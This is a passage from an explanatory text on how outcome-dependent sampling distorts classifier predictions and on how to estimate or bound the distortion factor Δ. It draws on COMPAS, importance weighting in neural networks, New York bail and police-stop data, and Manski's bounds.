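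This example holds G's share fixed at a quarter of the records, but real selection usually changes the share as well. If Δ is 2 because half of G's negatives are missing, G shrinks to a sixth and everyone's error falls to 0.022. If Δ is 2 because every positive in G appears twice, G grows to 29% and the error rises to 0.038.

When a model leaves out group membership, the remaining features often contain some information about it. Suppose a quarter of the population lives in a neighborhood where 70% of people belong to G, and the rest live in one where 10% do. A model that includes the neighborhood but not the group overstates the risk by 0.093 in the first area and 0.013 in the second. The average error for G's members is 0.069, about half what it would be if the model included the group. But people outside G who live in the first area also have an error of 0.093.

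The cut-off determines whether it is better to concentrate the error or spread it. If a user acts on predictions above 0.25, the model with the group variable wrongly selects everyone in G, while the model without it selects nobody. With a cut-off of 0.22, the first model still selects only G, but the second selects the whole population.

Spreading the error also makes it harder to detect. In this example, for a given number of reference records, the expected Bias Scan score is about 70% lower when everyone has an error of 0.033 than when a quarter of people have an error of 0.133.

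### The COMPAS experiments

A model can have every variable needed to identify the subgroup and still be unable to single it out. Ravishankar and colleagues showed this with the COMPAS records of 7,214 defendants. To predict whether a defendant would be rearrested within two years, they used five categorical features: gender, race, degree of the charge, whether the person was under 25, and number of prior offenses (none, one to five, or more than five).

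In each trial, they randomly split the records into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and distorted only the training part, using the weighted resampling described earlier. They distorted the records of either all women or only white women, with values of Δ from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.25. They trained either a logistic regression or a random forest, ran Bias Scan on the test records, and compared the affected subgroup's score with the score their theory predicts for a consistent classifier. They averaged the results of 100 trials for each combination of subgroup, Δ and model.

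| Classifier | Whose records were distorted | Score at large Δ, compared with theory |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | All women | Almost identical |
| Random forest | All women | Slightly higher |
| Random forest | White women | Higher by a wider margin |
| Logistic regression | White women | Much lower |
| Logistic regression with an extra term for white women | White women | Almost identical |

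They also measured the overlap between the subgroup the scan returned and the one they had distorted, defined as the number of test records in both divided by the number in either. For large Δ, the overlap was close to 1 when they distorted all women's records. When they distorted only white women's records, it was about 0.9 with the forest but never rose much above 0.4 with the ordinary logistic regression.

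The ordinary logistic regression is additive, meaning it adds one amount to the log odds of every woman and another to the log odds of every white person. The amount for women can absorb log Δ if the distortion affects all women. But if it affects only white women, no choice of the two amounts will raise the odds for white women and leave everyone else's unchanged. Ravishankar and colleagues explain that the model instead learned two much smaller biases, one against all women and one against all white people.

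As an example, the table gives the predictions of an additive logistic regression fitted to 1,000 records, where the true rate is 0.2 for everyone and Δ is 4 for white women.

| Group | Records | Sampled rate | Prediction | Prediction bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 100 | 0.50 | 0.39 | +0.19 |
| Other women | 100 | 0.20 | 0.31 | +0.11 |
| White men | 300 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |
| Other men | 500 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.02 |

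The model's error for white women is about two-thirds as large as a consistent classifier's, and the model overstates the risk of other women by 0.11. It understates the risk of other men because a fitted logistic regression always matches the average rate in the training data for each category it has a term for. The average prediction for men must be 0.20, so if the prediction for white men is too high, the prediction for other men must be too low.

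These predictions would also mislead an auditor. With 1,000 reference records in the same proportions, the expected Bias Scan score is about 11 for all women and 8 for white women alone, so the scan would probably report all women. Half of them aren't in the affected subgroup, so the overlap would be 0.5. This would also explain the overlap of 0.4 in the COMPAS experiments if the scan usually reported all women and about 40% of them were white. An auditor who finds that a model moderately overstates women's risk may therefore be seeing a severe distortion that affects only some of them.

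Ravishankar and colleagues repaired the model by adding an interaction term, a variable that equals 1 for white women and 0 for everyone else. This let the model add a separate amount for white women, and the scores again matched the theory. But the repair makes the predictions for white women worse, because the model now learns the whole distortion. In the example, their prediction would rise from 0.39 to 0.50. Everyone else's predictions improve, returning to 0.20.

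The repair was easy because the experimenters had created the distortion and knew which term to add. A random forest doesn't need the added term, because a decision tree can split the records by gender and then split the women by race.

Ravishankar and colleagues think that the forests' scores exceeded the theoretical ones because data were sparse. When Δ is large and the subgroup is small, some combinations of features have few or no training records of people who were not rearrested. Suppose 20 training records share the same features, the true rate is 0.5 and Δ is 10. The sampled rate is then 0.91, so there is a 15% chance that all 20 are positive. If they are, a tree that isolates these records would predict that rearrest is certain.

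Such random errors raise the audit score on average. At a true rate of 0.5, a prediction of 0.91 adds about 0.55 per record to the expected score, while one of 0.83 adds 0.29 and one of 0.99 adds 1.61. Predictions that vary evenly around 0.91 therefore produce a higher score than if they all equaled 0.91. This explanation fits the wider margin for white women, who had fewer training records than women as a whole. If it is right, the excess would disappear with more training data.

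### When the model has the wrong form

If a logistic model is correct, outcome-dependent sampling, as in case-control data, changes only its intercept. Most models don't meet this condition, and unlike the COMPAS model, which lacked one known term, they are wrong in ways that nobody has identified. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) also cites a proof that only the logistic curve has this property. With any other curve linking the features to the probability, the sampling would make the weights wrong even if the model were correct.

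Xie and Manski (1989), in *The Logit Model and Response-Based Samples*, criticized researchers for routinely relying on this result. They argued against analyzing such samples as if they were random unless one really believes in the logistic form. When the form is wrong, they wrote, the unweighted estimates have no natural interpretation.

Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, give a fictitious example in which sampling bias reverses the estimated direction of an effect. Half of a population eats oatmeal, and a tenth has a family history of some rare disease, independently of diet. Oatmeal protects people without a family history but greatly increases the risk for people with one. An additive logistic regression has to give oatmeal a single effect on the odds of disease. It estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds by about 4.0 when fitted to a large random sample,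 but by 0.44 when fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people.

The predictions change as well. With equal numbers of sick and healthy people, Δ is about 57 here. The last column of the table shows the predictions after the standard correction, which divides the odds by Δ.

| Family history | Oatmeal | True risk | Model fitted to a random sample | Model fitted to equal numbers, then corrected |
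|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| No | Yes | 0.005% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Yes | No | 1.8% | 6.6% | 26% |
| Yes | Yes | 27% | 22% | 14% |

An additive model can't represent the true pattern, so both models are wrong for some people. The sampling determines who gets the worst predictions. People with a family history who avoid oatmeal have a true risk of 1.8%, but the corrected model predicts 26%.

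This happens because the fit of a logistic regression depends most on people whose probability is near 0.5, where a change in the log odds changes the probability most. In the random sample, only people with a family history have risks high enough to affect the fit much, and oatmeal harms them. In the other sample, the risk for people with no family history who avoid oatmeal rises from 0.7% to 28%, so they now affect the fit too. People with no family history who do eat oatmeal are almost never ill in the data.

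Fithian and Hastie point out that the model fitted to unlimited data is generally different for every Δ. Sampling two healthy people for each sick one would give yet another estimate of the effect of oatmeal. The bias from the odds formula interacts with the error a misspecified model would make on undistorted data, so one can't calculate the model's error by adding the two.

A competent analyst might notice an effect that reverses direction between groups, which is an extreme case. But Fithian and Hastie argue that perfect specification is unattainable in practice. A model with 1,000 features could include all 500,500 squares and pairwise products and still lack cubic terms.

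Xie and Manski preferred Manski and Lerman's 1977 method, which weights the records to make up for the sampling. Weighting makes the fitted model the best approximation of its form to the true rates, even if the form is wrong, but it increases random error. Fithian and Hastie simulated a population in which 1% of cases were positive and the logistic model was wrong, drew about 2,000 records with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and repeated this 1,000 times. Weighting reduced the squared bias of the coefficients from 0.15 to 0.023 but raised their variance from 0.043 to 0.16, so the total error was nearly the same, 0.18 with weights and 0.19 without. With more data, weighting would have a clearly lower total error, because the variance shrinks but the bias of the unweighted estimate doesn't.

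Their own method did better than both, with a squared bias of 0.005 and a variance of 0.025. It uses a rough first model to pick out the records with surprising outcomes. But it needs the full data set to choose from, so it can't correct for selection that has already happened.

Analysts who use weights only if the model fails a test of fit can be misled, as Lumley (2017) shows in *Robustness of semiparametric efficiency in nearly-true models for two-phase samples*. If a model is wrong in the least favorable way, the resulting bias can cancel the advantage of the unweighted estimate even when the misspecification is too small to detect reliably. In Lumley's analysis, this happened when the best possible test would have detected the misspecification less than 75% of the time, and sometimes as little as 25%. Tests available in practice would detect it less often. These results concern the worst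 case, but Lumley notes that a typical misspecification might do much less harm.

### Small subgroups and regularization

Even a model with the right variables and form may learn a distortion only partly if it has few records from the subgroup. Most software applies regularization, a penalty that discourages large distinctions based on little evidence. This pulls the predictions for a small subgroup toward the overall pattern, an effect called shrinkage.

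A simple version predicts a weighted average of the subgroup's own rate in the training data, p̃, and the rate among everyone else, m. If w is the weight on the subgroup's own rate, then on average

**prediction − true rate = w(p̃ − p) + (1 − w)(m − p).**

The first term is the part of the sampling distortion that the model transmits. The second is shrinkage error, which arises if the subgroup really differs from everyone else. In the next table, m is 0.2, Δ is 2, and w is n/(n + 100) for a subgroup with n training records.

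| Records in the subgroup | Weight w | Average error if the true rate is 0.2 | Average error if the true rate is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | +0.027 | −0.126 |
| 100 | 0.5 | +0.067 | −0.014 |
| 900 | 0.9 | +0.120 | +0.134 |

In the third column, the subgroup has the same true risk as everyone else, so shrinkage only reduces the error, and collecting more records from the same source makes the predictions worse. In the fourth column, the subgroup's true risk is higher. With 25 records, the model understates that risk even though the sampling exaggerates it. With 100 records, the two errors happen to nearly cancel at that sample size.

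Zhioua and colleagues observed this kind of dampening. They created a version of an income data set in which 90% of men and 10% of women had the positive outcome, then trained models on 30 samples at each of several sizes. Models trained on small samples treated men and women more alike than models trained on large ones. Sex contributed little to the predictions when samples were small, and more as they grew. Small samples changed the measured gap between the groups by as much as 0.38 when the data were this unequal, and by almost nothing when half of each group had the positive outcome.

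Another experiment kept the sample size at 1,000 records and varied each group's share. When the groups' outcome rates were very unequal, making one group extremely rare reduced the gap in the model's treatment of the groups. When the rates were similar, it increased the gap. This fits the pattern above, because shrinkage hides a large difference between groups, while random error creates a difference where there is none.

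Zhioua and colleagues treated the difference between men and women as a real feature of the population. But a model can't determine from the training data whether a difference comes from the population or from selection, so it should dampen a difference due to selection in the same way. Their most striking results come from artificially extreme data, and the effect would be smaller for most real distortions.

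An analyst can measure the random part of the error by training the model on many samples of the same size and seeing how much the predictions vary. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides each group's error into variance, bias and noise. Variance is the error caused by predictions changing from one training set to another. Bias, in the paper's sense, is the extra error of the typical prediction across training sets compared with the best possible one. Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction.

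They argue that a difference in variance between groups calls for more data, while a difference in bias suggests the model is not flexible enough to fit both. They also warn that regularization can increase the bias for one group. Training a separate model for each group would prevent one group's pattern from influencing the other's predictions, but when they tried this, error rates rose for both groups because each model had fewer records to learn from.

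In an experiment on 32,561 census records, random forests predicted who earned over $50,000. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced the difference between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. Extrapolating this trend gave an estimated difference of about 0.04 that would remain with unlimited data.

None of the three parts includes differential sampling bias. In this scheme, the best possible prediction is the best one for the population that supplied the records. If selection distorted those records, that prediction is p̃, and a consistent classifier would have no bias in Chen and colleagues' sense but would still be wrong by p̃ − p. Their curve would level off just as smoothly if the census had missed many high-earning women. They say that correcting problems with the origin of the data is outside their scope.

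### Neural networks that fit their training data perfectly

Some neural networks are at the opposite extreme from a model that is too simple, with enough parameters to classify every training record correctly. Such a network can absorb a sampling distortion, and the usual remedy, importance weighting, may then fail to correct it. Importance weighting makes errors on some records count more than errors on others during training. If selection discarded half the negatives in G, for example, one would double the weight of those that remain.

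Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 small photographs of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to that number. Networks trained with different class weights agreed about individual images roughly as often as networks that differed only in their random starting values.

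The networks learned the distortion created by removing photographs of one class. They labeled more images as the class with more photographs, and weighting the other class to compensate did not restore the balance.

The explanation comes from theory about simpler networks. If a network classifies every training record correctly, it can keep improving its training score just by becoming more confident. As it does, the records closest to the boundary between the classes increasingly determine where the boundary lies. In the simplest case, the boundary settles where it leaves the widest possible gap between the classes. Doubling a record's weight doesn't move the record, so it doesn't move this boundary, but deleting a record can. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later formally explained why the weights lose their effect.

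The weights still had little effect when Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabeled 5% of the training images in each class, because the network could memorize the wrong labels too. They ran this test to check whether photographs of cats and dogs are a special case, since the right label is never in doubt and so there is no true rate between 0 and 1 to distort.

The effect of the weights does not always vanish. L2 regularization, which penalizes large values in the network's parameters, preserved some of it, as did batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Even when the weights work, the size of their effect depends on the strength of the L2 penalty, and Byrd and Lipton could offer no rule for choosing a penalty that makes the weights correct by the right amount.

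Stopping training early also preserves the effect, and this may be the most important qualification in practice. In another test, Byrd and Lipton adapted the language model BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. People usually train BERT for three or four passes on such a task, but with the more extreme weights the results took over 100 passes to settle. A model trained for the usual time would therefore still respond to the weights.

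*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of these experiments, using artificial data and unbalanced sets of photographs, and got consistent results. This makes the original finding more credible but doesn't show how far it extends to the much larger networks now in use.

Byrd and Lipton measured which label a network chose, not whether its probabilities were right. A network that is extremely confident about every training record tends to return probabilities near 0 or 1, so it is not a consistent classifier and the odds formula doesn't describe its errors. This mainly concerns data such as images and text, where nearly every record is unique. In the COMPAS data, many defendants share the same five features, and only some of them were rearrested. No model can classify all of them correctly from those features, so weights would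 keep their effect there however long one trained the network.

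## Estimating the size of the distortion

An analyst cannot estimate Δ from the training data alone and needs outside information. The simplest source is a written sampling plan. Without one, the analyst can collect a reference sample. If that is impossible too, the analyst can sometimes compare decision-makers who received similar cases by chance but selected different shares of them, though this requires the strongest assumptions.

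### A known sampling design

If the people who assembled the data recorded how many positives and negatives they started with, Δ can be calculated with simple arithmetic, without a model or new outcomes. Suppose a registry lists 600 people with a disease and 49,400 without it, and researchers draw 500 at random from each list. They keep 83% of the positives and 1% of the negatives, so Δ is about 82.

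Calculating Δ from the sampling plan assumes that nothing changed the records afterwards. Suppose a plan takes every positive and one in ten negatives, but only 60% of the negatives agree to take part, compared with 90% of the positives. The planned Δ is 10, but the actual Δ is 15. Routine data cleaning can also change Δ. Ravishankar and colleagues distorted the COMPAS data by redrawing records with replacement, which leaves many duplicates. If someone redrew a subgroup this way, with a true rate of positives of 0.2 and a Δ of 4, and the duplicates were then deleted, Δ would fall to about 2, because most of the duplicates are positives.

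A sampling plan also describes only one stage of selection. If the registry covers 80% of ill people but 20% of similar healthy people, it has a Δ of 4 before the researchers draw their sample. The distortions multiply, so a plan with a Δ of 10 would produce data with a Δ of 40.

Comparing the number of records of each outcome with the number planned reveals losses after the draw, but not a flaw in the original list. The best check for such a flaw is an independent figure for the subgroup's overall rate, such as a national estimate of how common the disease is. If one divides the odds of every prediction by the assumed Δ, the resulting probabilities should average to that figure across the subgroup.

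### A reference sample

Most data sets have no sampling plan, so the analyst has to compare them with reference records that are free of the distortion. Suppose everyone in a subgroup has the same features, and 333 of its 1,000 training records and 40 of its 200 reference records are positive. The odds of a positive record are 333/667 in the training data and 40/160 in the reference sample. The estimated Δ is the ratio of the first to the second, about 2.0.

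The uncertainty comes from a standard formula, in which the variance of the logarithm of an odds ratio is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts:

1/333 + 1/667 + 1/40 + 1/160 = 0.036.

The standard error is the square root of this, 0.19, and the 95% interval for Δ runs from about 1.4 to 2.9.

The reference sample contributes 87% of the variance. With unlimited training data, the interval would still be 1.4 to 2.8, whereas 800 reference records would narrow it to about 1.6 to 2.5.

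A prediction of 1/3 corresponds to a true rate of 0.26 if Δ is 1.4, the low end of the interval, and 0.15 if Δ is 2.9, the high end. The reference sample gives almost the same range without using Δ, since 40 positives out of 200 is a rate of 0.2 with an interval of about 0.14 to 0.26. Estimating Δ is therefore pointless for people who all share the same features. It is useful when the subgroup contains many combinations of features with a few reference records each, because if Δ is the same for all of them, every record helps to estimate it.

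Good reference samples are rare because collecting one requires decisions that people would normally avoid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses one from Monedo, an online lender that approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 borrowers accepted in the usual way. The odds ratio for the usual borrowers relative to the random sample is 0.33, with a 95% interval of about 0.30 to 0.36.

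That estimate may not measure a distortion in the relevant sense, although it looks precise and the apparent distortion is severe. Monedo approved loans automatically, and Kozodoi and colleagues think it selected borrowers mostly on recorded features. If so, Δ is close to 1 for applicants with the same features, and the accepted borrowers just had safer features. As further evidence, they note that Heckman-type models, which are meant for selection on unrecorded information, did poorly on these data. This is weak support, because such models can fail for other reasons, including the large number of features here (2,409).

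### Why a raw odds ratio can mislead

The odds ratio between two whole data sets depends on their mix of features as well as on Δ. Suppose the true rate is 0.1 in half of a subgroup and 0.9 in the other half, and Δ is 2 for everyone. The sampled rates are then 0.18 and 0.95. The overall rate is 0.5 in a reference sample, but in the training data it depends on how many records come from each half.

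| Make-up of the training data | Overall sampled rate | Raw odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Every positive and half the negatives | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Equal numbers from each half | 0.56 | 1.3 |
| Three times as many high-risk people | 0.76 | 3.1 |
| Three times as many low-risk people | 0.37 | 0.6 |

In the first row, selection depends only on the outcome. It halves the total number of negatives and leaves the positives alone, so the raw ratio equals Δ exactly. (The mix of features changes too, because the low-risk half loses more records.)

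In the second row, the training data and the reference sample have the same mix. This could happen under concept shift, if two counties have similar defendants but different rates of reoffending. The raw ratio then understates Δ. Doubling the odds moves a rate of 0.5 to 0.67, but it moves a rate of 0.1 or 0.9 only a little. The raw ratio is calculated from the overall rate, which is 0.5 in the reference sample and only slightly different in the training data, so it is too close to 1. More generally, when Δ is constant and the mix is the same, the raw ratio is always closer to 1 than Δ is, unless everyone has the same true rate.

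Statisticians call this property of odds ratios noncollapsibility. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which a randomly assigned treatment multiplies every patient's odds by 10. The patients' risks range from almost 0 to almost 1, and the odds ratio between the treated and untreated groups as a whole is only about 1.6.

The effect is usually much smaller. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026) gives an example in which an exposure doubles the risk of a disease that 22.5% of people develop, and men have twice the risk of women. The odds ratio is 2.43 overall and 2.50 after adjusting for sex. Pearce notes that the difference is trivial when the outcome is rare. An analyst studying a rare disease can therefore ignore this problem, but not the changes in mix in the last two rows of the table, which can make the raw ratio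 too high or even suggest a distortion in the wrong direction.

### Using the predictions to adjust for features

A simple regression avoids both problems. The analyst takes the classifier's prediction p̃ for each person in the reference sample and fits

**log odds of Y = 1 in the reference sample = a + log(p̃ / (1 − p̃)).**

The last term is an offset, a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1, so a is the only number to estimate. If the classifier is consistent and Δ is constant, then a = −log Δ.

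Fitting Δ means finding the number to divide everyone's predicted odds by so that the predictions add up to the observed number of positives. In the example above, 200 reference records would include about 100 people with a prediction of 0.18 and 100 with a prediction of 0.95. The predictions add up to 113, but only about 100 people are positive. Dividing the odds by 2 turns the predictions into 0.1 and 0.9, which add up to 100, so the estimated Δ is 2. This works for every row of the table because each prediction already takes the person's features into account.

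Medical researchers use the same regression to adapt a risk model to new patients. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* (2016) calls it recalibration in the large, and recommends it when the outcome may be more or less common than in the original data. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* (2026) uses it to adjust a model trained partly on related data from elsewhere. Bias Scan also fits this parameter, since its q estimates 1/Δ for the subgroup it is scoring.

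The regression estimates the distortion in the *predictions*, which can be smaller than the distortion in the data. In the earlier additive-model example, Δ was 4 for white women, but the model predicted 0.39 for them instead of 0.50. With a true rate of 0.2, the regression would return about 2.6, which is right for correcting this model's predictions for white women but too small for reweighting the data. The usual software also treats the predictions as exact, so its interval will be slightly too narrow.

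The main danger is that the reference sample is distorted too. Suppose patients volunteer for a free check-up, and those who are ill are 1.5 times as likely to come as similar patients who are well. The sample then has a distortion factor of 1.5, and the analyst will estimate a true Δ of 2 as 1.33. The analyst needs a second reference sample or a trustworthy figure for the overall rate to detect this, because the two data sets alone don't reveal it.

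### When Δ varies within the subgroup

If Δ varies within the subgroup, the regression estimates a single value that makes the predictions right on average. Suppose everyone has a true rate of 0.5, but Δ is 1 for half the subgroup and 4 for the other half. The predictions are 0.5 and 0.8. The estimated Δ is 2, and dividing everyone's odds by 2 gives 0.33 and 0.67. The average is now correct, but every prediction is wrong by 0.17, including the predictions that were right before the correction.

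One can look for such variation by also estimating the calibration slope, which is the coefficient on the predicted log odds, instead of fixing it at 1. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) includes this as another way to update a model. The slope should be 1 if the classifier is consistent and Δ is constant. In the last example it would be 0, because people with higher predictions have no higher risk. If Δ were instead 4 for people with a true rate of 0.1 and 1.5 for people with a true rate of 0.5, the slope would be about 1.8.

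A slope below 1 is harder to interpret. It can mean that Δ is larger for people with higher predictions, or that the model is overfitted and has learned noise in its training data as if it were a real pattern. Running the regression on held-back training data can help distinguish the two, because overfitting will lower the slope there too.

The slope also can't detect variation in Δ among people who have the same prediction. If a prediction of 0.5 is correct for men but corresponds to a true rate of 0.2 for women, one has to estimate Δ separately for each sex. Such splits soon leave too few reference records in each group. Dividing 200 records into four groups of 50, each with a true rate of 0.2, gives an interval for each group that runs from half the estimate to twice it. An estimate of 2 would then be barely distinguishable from no distortion.

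### The police-stop experiment

Ravishankar and colleagues faced these difficulties when they applied their theory to the 760,489 New York police stops. They had chosen the subgroup and Δ themselves in their COMPAS experiments, but had to estimate both for the stops.

They used the "less biased" set described earlier for comparison, which contains the stops with at least a 10% predicted chance of finding a weapon. A logistic regression predicted that chance from the precinct, the type of location and 18 recorded circumstances, such as a suspicious bulge or "furtive movements".

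They then split the data in half and kept only the comparison stops in the test half. In the training half, they kept the comparison stops and added back between 0% and 100% of the others, in steps of ten percentage points. At each step, they trained a random forest to predict from borough, sex and age whether the stopped person was Black, and ran Bias Scan on its predictions for the test half. Adding the low-probability stops raised the proportion of Black people in the training data, so the more of these stops they added, the more the forest's predictions for the comparison stops were too high.

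To calculate the score the theory predicts, Ravishankar and colleagues made two simplifying assumptions. They assumed the affected subgroup was the one Bias Scan found when all the stops were included, which was everyone under 70 stopped outside the Bronx. They also assumed that Δ was constant in this subgroup, and estimated it with a raw odds ratio comparing the subgroup's share of Black people at each step with its share when only the comparison stops were included. The estimate rose from 1 to 2.675. The observed scores followed the theoretical curve but were about 16% lower throughout.

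The first assumption makes the test less independent, because the scan chose the subgroup for its high score. Luck probably played a small part, since the test half had about 18,000 stops and the scan returned the same subgroup at every step after the first. But a smaller distortion in the Bronx would count as zero. The experiment also can't show whether the scan found the right people, because nobody knows who the right people are.

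The second assumption affects the size of the estimate. The paper attributes the 16% gap to variation in Δ, which is plausible, but a change in the mix of stops could also explain it. If officers made many of their low-probability stops in boroughs where most of the people they stopped were Black, the raw odds ratio would be too high, as in the third row of the earlier table. The theoretical score would then be too high even if Δ were constant. Separate odds ratios for each combination of borough, sex and age would help distinguish between the two explanations.

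The gap is smaller than it sounds because the score grows roughly with the square of log Δ. A constant Δ of about 2.5 would have produced the observed scores. But that value only summarizes the whole subgroup, and Δ could still be far from 2.5 for, say, young men in Brooklyn or older women in Queens.

### Decision-makers assigned by chance

A judge who released every defendant would create a perfect reference sample, because everyone's behavior after release would be on record. No such judge exists, but comparing strict and lenient judges can suggest what that sample would look like.

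Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random. Among defendants released by judges who release 70%, 30% commit misconduct, meaning they miss a court date or get arrested again. The misconduct rate is 32% for judges who release 80% and 34% for those who release 90%. All the judges face the same kinds of defendants, so the rate rises because more lenient judges also release riskier people. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 36%, an estimate of the true rate among all defendants. For the judges who release 70%, the raw odds ratio comparing released defendants with all defendants is then 0.76.

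*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024; final version in *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2025) applies this method to 567,687 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. The city's courts assign bail judges to shifts by rotation, so the assignment of defendants to judges is close to random within a given courtroom and shift. The 265 judges released 72% of defendants overall, and some released 85% or more. Arnold and colleagues adjusted each judge's figures for court and time, fitted a curve that gave more weight to the more precise figures, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%.

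The same extrapolation works for other averages. For example, one can plot the share of each judge's released defendants who have a prior felony conviction *and* commit misconduct. Extrapolating to a 100% release rate estimates that share among all defendants. Dividing it by the known share of all defendants who have such a conviction estimates the misconduct rate for that group. A linear regression depends on the outcomes only through averages of this kind, so one can estimate the model that everyone's outcomes would have produced without knowing how any detained person would have behaved.

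An earlier paper, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021), estimates misconduct rates of 34.6% for all white defendants and 43.6% for all Black defendants. Among those released, the rates were 27.1% and 33.6%, although the two papers' samples differ slightly. The raw odds ratios, comparing released defendants with all defendants, are about 0.70 for white defendants and 0.65 for Black defendants. Both are below 1, as the earlier analysis of bail predicts, but the difference between them is too small to rely on, given how much it depends on the choice of curve.

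### Selection and biased inputs in the bail model

Arnold and colleagues mainly studied the average difference in predicted risk between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. They also call this difference Δ, but it is not the distortion factor, so this section calls it the "score gap". A conventional linear model, trained on released defendants without using race, had a score gap of 2.5 percentage points, which means Black defendants received risk scores about 8% higher than white defendants with the same conduct.

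Correcting for selection barely changed the score gap, which went from 2.5 to 2.7 points, with a standard error of 1.0. The features, not selection, caused the gap. Among defendants who would behave the same way, for example, Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction, which could reflect biased policing in the past. A model that treats convictions as a sign of risk will then give Black defendants higher scores, even if it has learned from everyone's outcomes.

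To remove the gap, Arnold and colleagues measured how much each feature differed on average between Black and white defendants with the same conduct, then subtracted that difference from the Black defendants' values. This adjustment guarantees a score gap of zero for any linear model built on the adjusted features.

| Model | Score gap | Mean squared error, compared with the conventional model |
|---|---|---|
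| Conventional | 2.5 points | – |
| Corrected for selection | 2.7 points | About 12.5% lower |
| Corrected for selection, with adjusted features | 0 | 12.1% lower |

The gain in accuracy therefore comes from correcting selection, while adjusting the features makes the scores fairer but slightly less accurate. Selection may matter less for the gap because it makes both groups look safer by similar amounts, and much of that error cancels when the groups are compared. The 2021 paper reports a similar result for the racial gap in an algorithm's release recommendations. The estimated gap was 7.9 points with the correction and 1.2 points lower when based only on released defendants.

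The improvement in accuracy is surprisingly large. The conventional model's average prediction was 0.327, while the 2021 estimates imply a true average of about 0.39. Fixing this difference alone would lower the mean squared error by about 0.004, but the reported drop is about 0.03, from a starting value of 0.24. The rest must come from changes in the model's feature weights. The distortion may vary a lot between defendants. The comparison may also overstate the improvement, because the same extrapolated averages determine both the corrected model's weights and its measured error.

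### How the extrapolation can fail

The method assumes that judges are assigned to defendants at random. This can be partly tested by checking whether lenient and strict judges see defendants with similar features. Arnold and colleagues found no significant imbalance overall (p = 0.12).

This method also assumes that judges affect recorded misconduct only by deciding whom to release. But New York judges can require bail money, which defendants get back if they appear in court. If lenient judges ask for less money, the people they release may miss more court dates because they have less to lose, and the line will rise for reasons unrelated to selection. Counting only new arrests as misconduct gave similar results, which is a partial check because bail money gives defendants less reason to avoid arrest than to appear in court.

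The most fragile assumption concerns the shape of the curve beyond the most lenient judge. If it fails, reasonable curves can give different estimates. The score gap after correcting for selection was 2.1 points with a straight line and twice that, 4.2 points, with a quadratic curve. The choice of curve matters less when the most lenient person selects close to 100% of cases, so the method suits bail in New York better than decisions where even the most lenient person selects few.

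Different curves can agree and still give the wrong estimate. The Texas troopers described earlier searched a few percent of drivers at most, and those who searched more found contraband just as often. Any sensible curve through those points is flat, and extending it to a 100% search rate would imply that unsearched drivers carry contraband as often as searched ones. But the curve would also be flat if troopers picked at random from suspicious-looking drivers and searched no one else. In the earlier example, those drivers had a risk of 0.4 and the true rate was 0.2, so the extrapolation would put Δ at 1 when it is really 2.67.

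## Bounding the error when the distortion cannot be estimated

Without a sampling plan, a reference sample or a set of decision-makers with comparable cases, an analyst cannot estimate Δ. The analyst can still work out the range of true rates consistent with the data and with some limit on the distortion. How useful that range is depends mostly on whether the limit is believable.

### Why training data cannot reveal Δ

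Bareinboim and colleagues proved that different populations can produce identical data after selection. For example, if a classifier has learned a rate of 0.3, the true rate might be 0.1 with a Δ of 3.9, or 0.6 with a Δ of 0.29.

Adding features doesn't help, because each new combination of features has its own unknown true rate. An analyst can pick any Δ, divide the odds of every prediction by it, and get a population that would have produced exactly the observed data. *Flexible sensitivity analysis for observational studies without observable implications* (2018) uses this property to let the analyst vary the assumed selection process and see how the conclusions change, without changing the fit to the observed outcomes.

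The training data can't show whether a departure from an assumed formula for the true rates is real or a sampling distortion. For example, if an analyst assumes that the true log odds for white women are the sum of an amount for women and an amount for white people, any departure from that sum in the training data will look like a distortion, but it could equally be real.

### Bounds with no assumptions about selection

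Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, showed that one can limit the true rate just by counting the cases without outcomes. Suppose 60% of the people with certain features have recorded outcomes, and 30% of those outcomes are positive. Then 18% of all these people are known positives and 42% are known negatives. The other 40% could all be negative or all be positive, so the true rate lies between 0.18 and 0.58. If s is the share with recorded outcomes, the general formula is

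**s p̃ ≤ p ≤ s p̃ + 1 − s.**

The width of the range is 1 − s, the share of outcomes that are missing, whatever the outcome is.

Manski applied this to a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men in December 1985 and found 64 of them six months later, of whom 21 had a home. The share of all 106 who had a home was therefore between 20% and 59%. Interviewers found 14 of the 31 women, of whom 3 had a home, which gives a range of 10% to 65%. Among the people they found, men were more likely to have a home (33% against 21%), but the ranges overlap, so the share may have been higher among all the women than among all the men.

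Allowing for sampling error at each end widens the men's range further, to about 0.12 to 0.69. A larger survey would remove the extra width but not the original 0.40. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) makes the general point that such a range narrows only with a different and better type of data, such as data with fewer missing outcomes.

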